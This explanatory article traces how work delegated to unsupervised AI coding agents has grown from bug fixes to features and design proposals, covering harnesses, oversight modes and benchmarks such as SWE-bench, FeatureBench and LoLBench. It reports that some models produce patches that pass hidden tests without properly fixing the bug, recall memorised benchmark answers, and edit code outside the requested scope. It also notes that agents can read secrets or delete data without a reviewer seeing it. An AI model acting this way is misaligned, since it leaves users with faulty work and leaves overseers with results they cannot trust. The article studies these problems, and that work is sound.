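# How the range of software tasks given to unsupervised AI coding agents has grown

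## What coding agents do and what it means for them to work unsupervised

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as a complaint that part of a website has stopped working, and does the programming needed to meet it. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, it can also open a software project's files, change them, run the code and read the output, repeating these steps until the model judges the task finished. The best-known coding agents include Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot from the code-hosting company GitHub.

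Developers at first gave coding agents single bugs to fix. They now ask for new features and whole programs, and leave some of the design to the agents, often without watching the work. Agents now decide more of the work themselves, and developers check less of it. People tend to describe these two different changes as agents becoming "more autonomous".

### The agent's loop

Suppose the staff of a small online shop use an export button to download the day's orders, and one morning the button produces an empty file. A developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the project for the word "export", opens the three files that contain it, and finds that the button now sends dates in a format that the export code cannot read. It edits one line and runs the project's tests. One test fails because the edit, which fixed the export of orders, also broke the export of invoices, which relies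 on the same line. The agent reads the error message, undoes the edit, makes the correction in a different file and runs the tests again. This time they all pass, and the agent submits the change to the team for review with a short description.

This sequence is not scripted in advance, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it arises in OpenAI's agent. The software around the model sends it a long text, called the prompt, which contains the developer's request, standing instructions, a note on what the agent may access or change, and a list of tools, which are actions the model can request. The model then either writes a closing message to the developer or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model can't run anything itself, so the surrounding software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole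 text back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The loop therefore ends when the model judges the task finished and stops calling tools. Its message that the button works again doesn't prove that it does, so someone or something else has to check. On long runs, the prompt also keeps growing, and a model can take in only so much text at once. Near that limit, the agent replaces the history with a condensed version. Anthropic's user guide, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so a rule the developer gave at the start may be missing hours later.

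Programmers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, controls what information the model receives and limits what the agent can do. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 openly published coding agents and found that their harnesses varied widely. One gave the model no tools and left the user to find the right files, while another offered 37 types of action. But every agent that let the model choose its own steps also let it read, search, edit and run code, which is enough for the export button task.

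### Tests, pull requests and merging

A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with what should have happened. A test for the export button might create two made-up orders, trigger the export, and check that the file contains two lines. A project's tests together are called its test suite. The suite is an agent's main source of feedback during a run, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. The agent in the example noticed the broken invoices because a programmer had written a test for invoices. Without that test, all the others would have passed after the first edit, and the agent would have stopped there.

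Teams keep the shared, working version of a program (the main code) separate from changes in progress. Changes usually enter the main code through a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that a developer or an agent submits for checking. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the author makes a branch (an isolated line of work), records the changes there, and opens a pull request to propose adding them to the main code. Other people can then see exactly which lines would change (the diff), comment on single lines, and check whether the automated tests passed. Accepting the changes into the main code is called merging. Merging is separate from releasing the new version to users, though some teams release automatically soon after each merge.

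Merge review is the check between opening a pull request and merging it. A person, another agent, or both can do it. Large projects often divide the responsibility, so that changes to the payment code, for example, need approval from a particular person, called the code owner. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes how the site asks code owners for a review once the author marks a change as ready, and how it shows any approvals still missing.

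### Task scope and oversight

Task scope is how much of the work the agent must decide for itself. Oversight is the checking that people do, whether at each step while the agent runs, before the merge, or only after release.

People usually check each step through step approval, in which the harness stops the agent and asks a person to permit a single action. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before every file edit and every command. It also has an automatic mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, in which a second AI system screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. This screening is a safety mechanism, as Anthropic says, but no person takes part in it. People can also watch a run without approving anything. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers working with their agents and had them draw diagrams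 of how they supervised. The developers distinguished monitoring, in which they followed the agent's reasoning and commands, from waiting, in which they left it running and turned to other tasks or, in one case, to YouTube. They drew the review of the finished work as a separate stage.

Teams differ at least as widely in who reviews an agent's code before it is merged. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide for managers, advises teams to let an agent do the first review and to leave the final review and the merge to engineers. StrongDM, a software company, set up a team with the opposite rule. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, StrongDM co-founder McCarthy (2026) states it as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". That team describes what a user should be able to do with the product, often keeps those descriptions outside the code, and has a language model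 judge whether the software satisfies them. Other teams may skip review without having a rule against it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of how people and agents divide the work on pull requests, found changes that went straight from development to merge with no recorded review, although a colleague may have read the code elsewhere.

Some teams accept that they will find certain mistakes only once the code is in use. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which agents wrote all the code. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Lopopolo argues that because agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, waiting for review holds up a lot of work, while fixing mistakes takes little effort. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly.

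Step approval and merge review also catch different problems. Suppose the agent that repaired the export button had opened a file of customer passwords during its search. The diff would show one corrected line and no trace of the password file. As Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without affecting the code that a reviewer later sees. So "unsupervised" can mean that no person approves the agent's steps, or that no person reads the result before it goes into use, and either can be true without the other. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub's background agent takes on simple tasks from a team's backlog and works on them alone in a temporary environment, after which people can review the changes in a pull request. Its run is unsupervised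 even if someone reviews the changes before merging them. Conversely, a developer might approve every command and then merge the change without reading it.

The size of a task doesn't determine either kind of oversight. A company could ask an agent to build a complete accounting program and keep it in manual mode, with an engineer approving the plan, every edit and every command for a week. Lopopolo's team, by contrast, has agents that run in the background, look for code that breaks the team's rules and propose small clean-up changes. Most of these changes would take a person under a minute to review, and the system can merge them automatically.

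Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's makers can choose its autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The makers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weaker one run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. The paper's five levels therefore describe the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who only monitors.

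Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but doubt that an organisation can set the two freely. They argue that the less often a person is there to correct mistakes, the more an organisation has to narrow what the agent can reach. They would accept a system that scans new legislation around the clock because it can only read, and one that alters official records if a human operator triggers each step. They see the greatest obstacles where an agent has wide powers and little supervision. Their argument is about how to design systems for regulated settings such as public administration, and they don't support it with measurements. By reach they mean access to tools and data, which is separate from both the scope of a task and how closely it is supervised. An agent correcting a typing error may hold the password to a live database, while one designing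 a whole system may work in a sealed environment. Even so, teams probably can't set scope and supervision freely either. A person can sensibly approve the dozen steps of a small repair, but over several hundred steps the same person will either hold up the work or start approving without looking, so larger tasks push teams towards checking the result instead.

### The ladder of scope

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, illustrates scope by describing how the company's employees progress. A new engineer receives a task that someone else has specified, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." A more experienced engineer receives a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention, such as what the team should build next quarter.

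Each of these tasks leaves more undecided than the one before. The export button request specifies the fault and the desired result, so the engineer only has to find the cause and correct it. With the slow network, the engineer has to decide what to measure, which explanations to test and what would count as a solution. For the question about next quarter, somebody first has to choose a goal.

Bug fixes belong on the lowest rung and features mostly on the middle one. For example, "Let customers pay in instalments" gives the agent a goal, and the agent decides where to store the payment plan, what the customer sees and what happens when a payment fails. System design can be on the middle or top rung. Building a booking system for a clinic is on the middle rung because the agent chooses the parts and how they fit together, but a person has already decided that the clinic needs a booking system.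 If the agent has to work out what the clinic needs, the task is on the top rung.

The match is rough, because a feature with a ten-page specification may leave less to decide than a bug that nobody understands, and Anthropic's slow network is itself a fault. Scope is also different from the amount of work. Renaming something in a thousand files takes a long time but involves almost no decisions.

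Anthropic reports that in its own engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that its models remain much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI's guide recommends delegating slightly less: agents write the first version of well-specified features, while engineers handle architecture and ambiguous product requirements. Both companies sell coding agents, and OpenAI's guide relies on measurements from August 2025, which are old for this subject.

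### From code completion to delegation

Within a few years, coding tools went from suggesting code to working for hours on their own. Code completion came first. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, dates the completion tool Tabnine to around 2018 and the preview of GitHub Copilot to June 2021, with general release a year later. *Programming by Chat* (2026) notes that the first Copilot suggested code at the cursor and could not run any of it. Chat assistants followed, and developers copied code from the answers into their own files. Research systems such as SWE-agent were already running code in 2024, but agents of this kind entered everyday use in 2025. In February of that year, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for accepting a model's code without reading the diff. By 2026, agents were working for hours and handing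 parts of the job to other agents. Lopopolo reports single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers slept, and one developer in the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed wrote of leaving agents to run for days. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), over the same period the tools gained wider access to the development process while developers became less involved in checking each action.

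## Fixing reported bugs

SWE-bench is the standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) for measuring how well coding agents repair faults like the broken export button. Researchers built it from real bugs and the fixes made for them.

### How a bug report becomes a test

Open-source projects often keep a public record of their faults on GitHub. A user files a report, which GitHub calls an issue. Later a programmer opens a pull request with a fix, often together with a test that will catch the fault if it returns. The project's maintainers, who decide what enters the main code, then merge it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used such records to create tasks for testing AI. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They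 then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the project as it stood just before the fix, with the text of the issue as its prompt. It does not receive the programmer's fix or the hidden tests that decide the result. Some of these, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, called pass-to-pass tests, already pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, to check that the fix broke nothing else. A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and a model's score, the resolved rate, is the share of tasks it resolves.

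OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the solution to a very small task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks usernames against a pattern of permitted characters but, according to the issue, also accepts names that end in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either at the end of a text or just before a final newline, so "maria" plus a newline gets through. The programmer's fix replaces the dollar sign with a stricter symbol in both the check for plain English letters and the check for other alphabets.

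An agent given this task has to find the file, notice that the pattern appears twice, and edit both lines. A fail-to-pass test for the bug would submit a name ending in a newline, which the old code accepts, and check that the new code rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests would submit ordinary names, so an agent that made the code reject every name would fail.

Partial repairs also fail. Jimenez and colleagues describe a bug in Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, that made it format one heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, so its repair failed a test that switched the setting off.

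### From 2% to saturation

In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant, and the researchers' program pasted them into the prompt. The model wasn't working as an agent, since it had to write its changes in one go without running anything. The poor search was only part of the reason for the low score. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the real fix had changed, Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8%.

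Some of the tasks were also unfair, because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected good fixes. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks kept after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts the leading models at 40% to 52% on this set in early 2025. According to OpenAI, the best score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives 96.0%. At that level a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for their scores to show which is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, doesn't list SWE-bench Verified.

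The first and last of these figures are not strictly comparable. Claude 2 was tested on all 2,294 tasks, including the unfair ones, and had no tools. Later models were tested on a subset of 500 that engineers had judged solvable, and could search the project and run its code. The rise therefore reflects better models, better harnesses and fairer tasks, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

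Other versions of the benchmark use the same format with different material. Claude Opus 5 resolved 89.5% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which cover nine programming languages. It resolved 59.4% of those in SWE-bench Multimodal, where the reports include screenshots or design sketches.

### Flawed tasks and leaked answers

By early 2026, OpenAI doubted that the last few points on SWE-bench Verified meant anything. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In most of the flawed tasks, the tests were too strict. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the request, so a solution that did the same job under another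 name failed. Other tests checked work that the task didn't describe. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in one pull request, and the task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed, and OpenAI audited only the tasks that had given o3 trouble. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the share at 5% to 10%. The two may be applying different standards. But OpenAI describes its 82 as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person, and Claude Opus 5, which scores 96%, fails only about 20 tasks in all, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82. Either many of the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought, or models can somehow predict what the hidden tests require.

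OpenAI found evidence that models remember some of the fixes. The bugs and their fixes have been public for years, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks over as many as 15 turns, and all three could reproduce parts of some solutions. Given only the ID number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced both the description of the bug and the two-line fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the request never clearly mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of Django. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much remembering fixes raises a model's score.

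OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that requires larger changes and also includes new features. It soon withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are so strict that they lower scores by rejecting good work, while weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete fixes. Anthropic still reports scores on the benchmark, with 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

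These audits make it hard to say whether a model at 96% is better than one at 93%. The rise from 2% is much less in doubt, since most of the tasks are sound by either estimate.

### Why teams delegated this task first

Someone has already done much of the work before an agent starts fixing a reported bug. They have used the software, noticed unexpected behavior, decided it was a bug, and written it down. The issues in SWE-bench average 195 words and often include steps to reproduce the problem.

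The change is usually small. Jimenez and colleagues found that the programmers' own fixes added or removed 32.8 lines on average, in projects of around 438,000 lines. A few very large fixes raise that average, and in the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR studied, the average was about 17 lines. A developer can review the whole of such a change in a few minutes and easily undo it if it turns out badly.

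A test can also show whether the repair worked, so nobody has to judge it. This helps the agent during its run and lets the companies that build models score thousands of attempts automatically. Jimenez and colleagues collected another 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes solely for training.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch (a proposed set of edits) can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge. For its 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the tasks. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

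METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had been merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ, and projects change their standards, so METR scored the models relative to this figure. A model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches, because 34 is half of 68. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

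The maintainers sorted their objections into three groups. Some patches had poor code quality because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the bug but broke something else. The most serious group didn't properly fix the reported bug, even though they passed every hidden test. The Claude models improved in a different way with each release. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Maintainers accepted few extra patches from Claude 4 Opus, though many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed and drew complaints only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, on which GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models. METR found signs that scores from maintainers were rising more slowly than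 test scores, but it calls this evidence weak, and the difference shrinks when only the leading models are included.

METR doesn't read the result as a limit on what the models can do, because it thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The models had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the patch after a first review. The conditions were also artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and some may have recognised the human fixes. They were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. None of the models is recent; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

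METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found similar results on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two big open-source projects, for which the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way because there were so few tasks. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood, usually because of missing tests, bad formatting or generally poor code. The later study used maintainers as judges partly because METR's own staff had done the judging in this one.

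Newer models still lose points when graders look beyond the tests. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark on the data company Snorkel's site, has a basic measure and a stricter one that also judges the work's taste and design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks on the basic measure and 15.9% on the stricter one. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, which put it ahead on the stricter measure. The tasks include open-ended features, so these drops don't reflect bug fixing alone.

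FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, penalises changes outside the scope of the request. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did worse on it when the model worked harder, because it kept tidying up code it hadn't been asked to touch. With a short instruction to stay within the task, the model succeeded at most of the affected tasks. METR's guess about better instructions therefore seems right, at least for this fault.

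### Bugs that nobody has reported

All of these benchmarks start from a person's description of the problem. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an agent a whole project and tells it to find and fix all the bugs, with no hint of what or where they are. To build the tasks, the researchers, most of them at Meta, searched the history of each of 100 projects for the moment when it contained the most bugs that were later fixed. This gave them 4,068 bugs in 22 programming languages. They kept only bugs that a careful reader could recognise from the project itself, for instance because the code contradicts its documentation. Three language models had to agree that each bug met this standard, and human reviewers checked a sample of 50.

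The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. Claude Opus 5, which resolves 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified, fixed 1.3%. The researchers then gave two of the models different kinds of help on 20 of the projects, which contain 684 of the bugs.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
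| Exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The users' bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Reports and exact lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Reports and exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Given the bug reports, Sol fixed three quarters of the bugs. Lieret and colleagues conclude that identifying and locating a bug is harder than repairing it. Their figures suggest that identifying matters more than locating. An agent told exactly which lines to change, but not what is wrong with them, still fails on four out of five bugs. When Sol already has the reports, adding the line numbers raises its fix rate by only three percentage points. The user mainly contributes the knowledge that the program should behave differently.

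The agents also seem to stop early. They could take up to 1,000 steps and 12 hours per project, but Sol averaged 233 steps, so most of its runs probably ended because the model treated the job as finished. Repeated attempts help somewhat. On the five projects with the most bugs, one run of Luna fixed 1.6% of them, and ten separate runs combined fixed 4.1%. In some runs, later edits undid repairs that had worked.

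The 4.7% score may leave out useful work, because the benchmark gives agents no credit for repairing real bugs that nobody later reported and fixed. At most 28% of the files that any model changed were connected to a known bug, and nobody has established how many of the other edits were improvements. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. The faulty lines had typically gone unchanged for 481 days when the agent began, and the real fix came another 293 days later. The results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1.

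Even a low fix rate can be worth the money. Sol's runs cost about $7,000 and fixed around 190 bugs, or roughly $38 per bug. Luna, a much cheaper model, fixed about 100 for $224. These figures exclude the time a maintainer would need to separate the real repairs from the agent's other changes.

Agents have had far more success with security flaws than with other unreported bugs. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The contrast may arise because, as Lieret and colleagues point out, a crash or a way to break in is wrong in any program, whereas most of the bugs in SWE-sweep are wrong only in light of what that program is meant to do.

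An agent can also introduce a new, unreported bug while carrying out an ordinary request. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a bug introduced by the first. In one pair, a contributor to the testing tool pytest changed how it recognises folders of installed packages, relying on a marker file that Python normally creates. Reviewers approved the change, but about three weeks later someone found that conda, a popular installation tool, doesn't create that file, and a second pull request fixed the problem. The researchers gave agents the first task from each of 212 such pairs, then used the tests from the second pull request to check whether the agents had avoided the same bug.

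Across eleven models, agents completed the original task 60.7% of the time, but they completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both 24.5% of the time. All eleven models missed one defect whose eventual repair took a single line. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models and asked for a repair, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time.

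This is the same pattern as in SWE-sweep, but it doesn't show that agents are more careless than people. Every task involves a mistake that a human programmer made and the merge review missed, so those programmers would score zero. The fairer reading is that reviewers should be as suspicious of an agent's change as of a colleague's.

Asking agents to take more care has mixed results. A prompt that told the agent to think about unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 18.4% to 31.6% and lowered its success on the original tasks by only two points. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 got worse on both measures. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed its finished work, it avoided more defects, reaching 35.9%, but its success on the original tasks fell from 77.8% to 68.4% because some of its corrections broke correct code.

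### Eight hundred fixes at Anthropic

The largest practical case comes from Anthropic, and its bugs were more like the reported ones in SWE-bench than the unreported ones in SWE-sweep. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in the company's API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a service. The errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

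The estimate is one person's and comes from the company that sells the model, but it isn't excessive, since four years for 800 fixes allows a little over one working day for each. The drop in errors is better evidence than the number of fixes because it measures what happened in use. Many jobs lack such evidence, but here the type of fault was already known, and an error count could show whether the repairs were working, much as a hidden test does.

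Anthropic doesn't say how closely the engineer checked each change. Reading 800 fixes at ten minutes each would take about 133 hours, most of a working month.

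## Adding features to existing software

A feature request describes something a program should start doing, whereas a bug report describes something it does wrong. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to let customers pay in instalments. The agent has to work out what the request covers, including what happens when a customer returns half of an order after two payments. It has to find every part of the program that assumes a single payment, which may include the checkout, the refunds and the export button. It also has to design the new code's interface, meaning the names, inputs and outputs through which the rest of the program will use it. Customers who still pay all at once should notice no difference.

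*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much bigger such tasks can be than bug fixes. The benchmark contains 200 features from 24 Python projects. The table compares its average task that extends an existing project with the average SWE-bench task.

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the description | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the human solution | 33 | 790 |
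| Files involved | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Functions involved | 3 | 29 |
| Tests that must change from failing to passing | 9 | 63 |

The gap is partly deliberate, because Zhou and colleagues kept only features that needed more than 100 lines of code, while teams also ask for many smaller ones. The long descriptions settle many choices that an ordinary request would leave to the agent. Hidden tests call the new code by name, so the description has to give the exact names, inputs and outputs.

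Agents still did far worse on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but only 5.2% of the feature tasks from the same projects. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark that sorts its tasks into three tiers by scope, found a similar decline between tiers. Across 12 models, the average resolved rate fell from 55.2% in the lowest tier to 20.4% in the middle and 7.4% in the highest.

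### Rebuilding a feature that once existed

SWE-bench takes each of its tasks from one pull request. That method suits features poorly, because programmers often build a feature over several pull requests spread across months. FeatureBench starts from finished software and removes a feature. A program picks a file of tests that covers one feature, runs it alongside tests for other parts of the project, and records which functions each test uses. It then removes the functions that only the feature needs. The remaining project must still pass the other tests but fail the feature's own. The program then writes a description of the missing feature, and the agent has to rebuild it.

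As on SWE-bench, the agent succeeds only if every test passes, old and new. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex had the best score, 12.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 11.0%. Both passed more than 40% of the new feature's tests on average, so they had usually built part of it. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's most common error was using a name that wasn't available at that point in the code. They attributed this to the model editing one file without restoring the references that file needed to other files. The model also tended to guess what another file contained instead of opening it.

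In May 2026 the benchmark's team added newer models' scores on a "lite" set of 30 tasks to its results page, LiberCoders' *FeatureBench*. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 14 of them (46.7%), up from 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lite set is easier than the full set of 200, on which Claude Opus 4.5 resolved only about half that share, so 46.7% probably overstates how Claude Opus 4.7 would do on the full set. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which would score higher still if they continued the trend.

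FeatureBench also has a second kind of task, in which the agent must build the same sort of function from scratch, given only the description and the interface. Zhou and colleagues say this is substantially harder because the agent can't infer from surrounding code how the feature should behave. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 13.9% of the tasks that extend a project and 5.9% of those from scratch. But the published percentages imply that only 34 of the 200 tasks are from scratch, so 5.9% is two tasks. Two of the weaker models did slightly better from scratch. The explanation is plausible, but these results are too few and too mixed to confirm it.

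Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues let the agents see the tests that would decide the result, GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 19 of the 30 lite tasks instead of 6, and Gemini 3 Pro resolved 18 instead of 3. Some of that gain may come from code written to fit those particular tests. Even so, both models could evidently write most of the code but had lacked a precise account of the required behaviour and a way to find their own mistakes. SWE-sweep's agents had the same trouble with bugs, which they could mostly repair once somebody had described them.

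### From a list of changes to a design proposal

Teams often plan several features together for the next version of a product. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns 115 real version upgrades from 17 open-source projects, in five programming languages, into tasks. The agent receives the older version of the project and a "roadmap" of what the next version should do, usually divided into about five parts. The roadmap gives the names, default values and error behaviour of the new functions but doesn't explain how to write them. The agent has two hours to finish the upgrade. In the median upgrade, the project's programmers had changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files.

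An upgrade counts as resolved only if every part passes its tests. Xu and colleagues also compute a completion score that weights each part by its complexity, so an agent that finishes four of five equally weighted parts scores 0.8 for that upgrade. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 39.1% of upgrades resolved and an average completion score of 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 32.2% and GPT-5.4 resolved 29.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on user interfaces and graphics (9 of 14 upgrades resolved) and worst on machine learning and data tools (11 of 36). Changing the harness made almost no difference to its total. As with FeatureBench, the scores don't cover Claude Opus 5 or later models.

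A roadmap of this kind comes after somebody has made most of the design decisions. Large open-source projects start earlier, with a proposal that the community discusses before anyone writes the code. One such proposal led Python's developers to replace its parser, the part that works out the structure of a program's text. The proposal explained what the new parser should do and why, but the developers still had to work out how to connect it to the rest of Python.

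*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 of these proposals, from 29 systems that include Python and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The proposals average about 5,000 words, roughly the length of a FeatureBench description, but contain far less detail about the code. Only 7.3% of the classes (named units of code) that the programmers went on to add or change appear by name in the proposal, compared with 38.7% for FeatureBench.

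Two good programmers might build the same proposal differently, so the tests that decide success use each system only through its public interface. Peng and colleagues thought the projects' own tests covered too little, so they made deliberately wrong versions of the real solution, for instance by leaving out a promised feature, and wrote extra tests to catch those that the existing tests had missed.

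The best result on LoLBench in September 2026 was 14%, from Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 5%, depending on the harness. LoLBench also gives credit for finished sections of a proposal, and by that measure Claude Opus 5 completed 26.3%. Both models score about 96% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), so similar scores on bug fixes may hide a real difference on larger work.

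Before completing a first attempt at a solution, the agents spent 60% of their steps searching for the right places in the code, but missed places were still the largest cause of failure. Each agent opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human programmers had changed, and nearly all the agents edited between 37% and 65% of those files. In the typical failure, the agent changed only some of the files it needed to. For example, it might add instalments to the checkout but leave the refund code unchanged.

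Peng and colleagues then gave three agents more help by adding to each proposal a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the real solution.

| Model and harness | Proposal only | With file list and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

With this help, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that had resolved almost nothing, did better than Claude Opus 5 had without it. The added material may have helped by showing the agents where to work and by giving them names that the tests required. Claude Opus 5 still failed on two thirds of the proposals with this material, so writing the code remained difficult.

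The comparison with RoadmapBench also suggests that tasks are harder when more is left for the agent to decide. The median solution in LoLBench changes about 2,800 lines, fewer than in RoadmapBench, yet a newer and stronger Claude model resolved a much smaller share of the tasks. Other differences may contribute, since the two benchmarks use different systems and LoLBench's are very large. But the experiment with the added interfaces used the same tasks and models throughout, and it shows that the amount left to the agent matters a good deal.

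### One feature in several stages

A team rarely finishes a feature with a single request. A shop might first ask an agent to let customers pay in three equal instalments, then to let them pay off the balance early, and then to handle refunds on partly paid orders. If nobody checks the work between requests, the agent builds each addition on its earlier code, including any mistakes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, studied this situation at the technology company Tencent. They define four levels of delegation by what the user says after a stage has gone wrong. For example, suppose the three instalments add up to one cent less than the price. At L1, the user tells the agent how to fix the error, by adding the missing cent to the last payment. At L2, the user describes the fault by saying that the payments don't add up to the price. At L3, the user says only that the first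 stage failed. At L4, the user doesn't mention the failure and asks for early repayment, so the agent has to discover the missing cent by itself.

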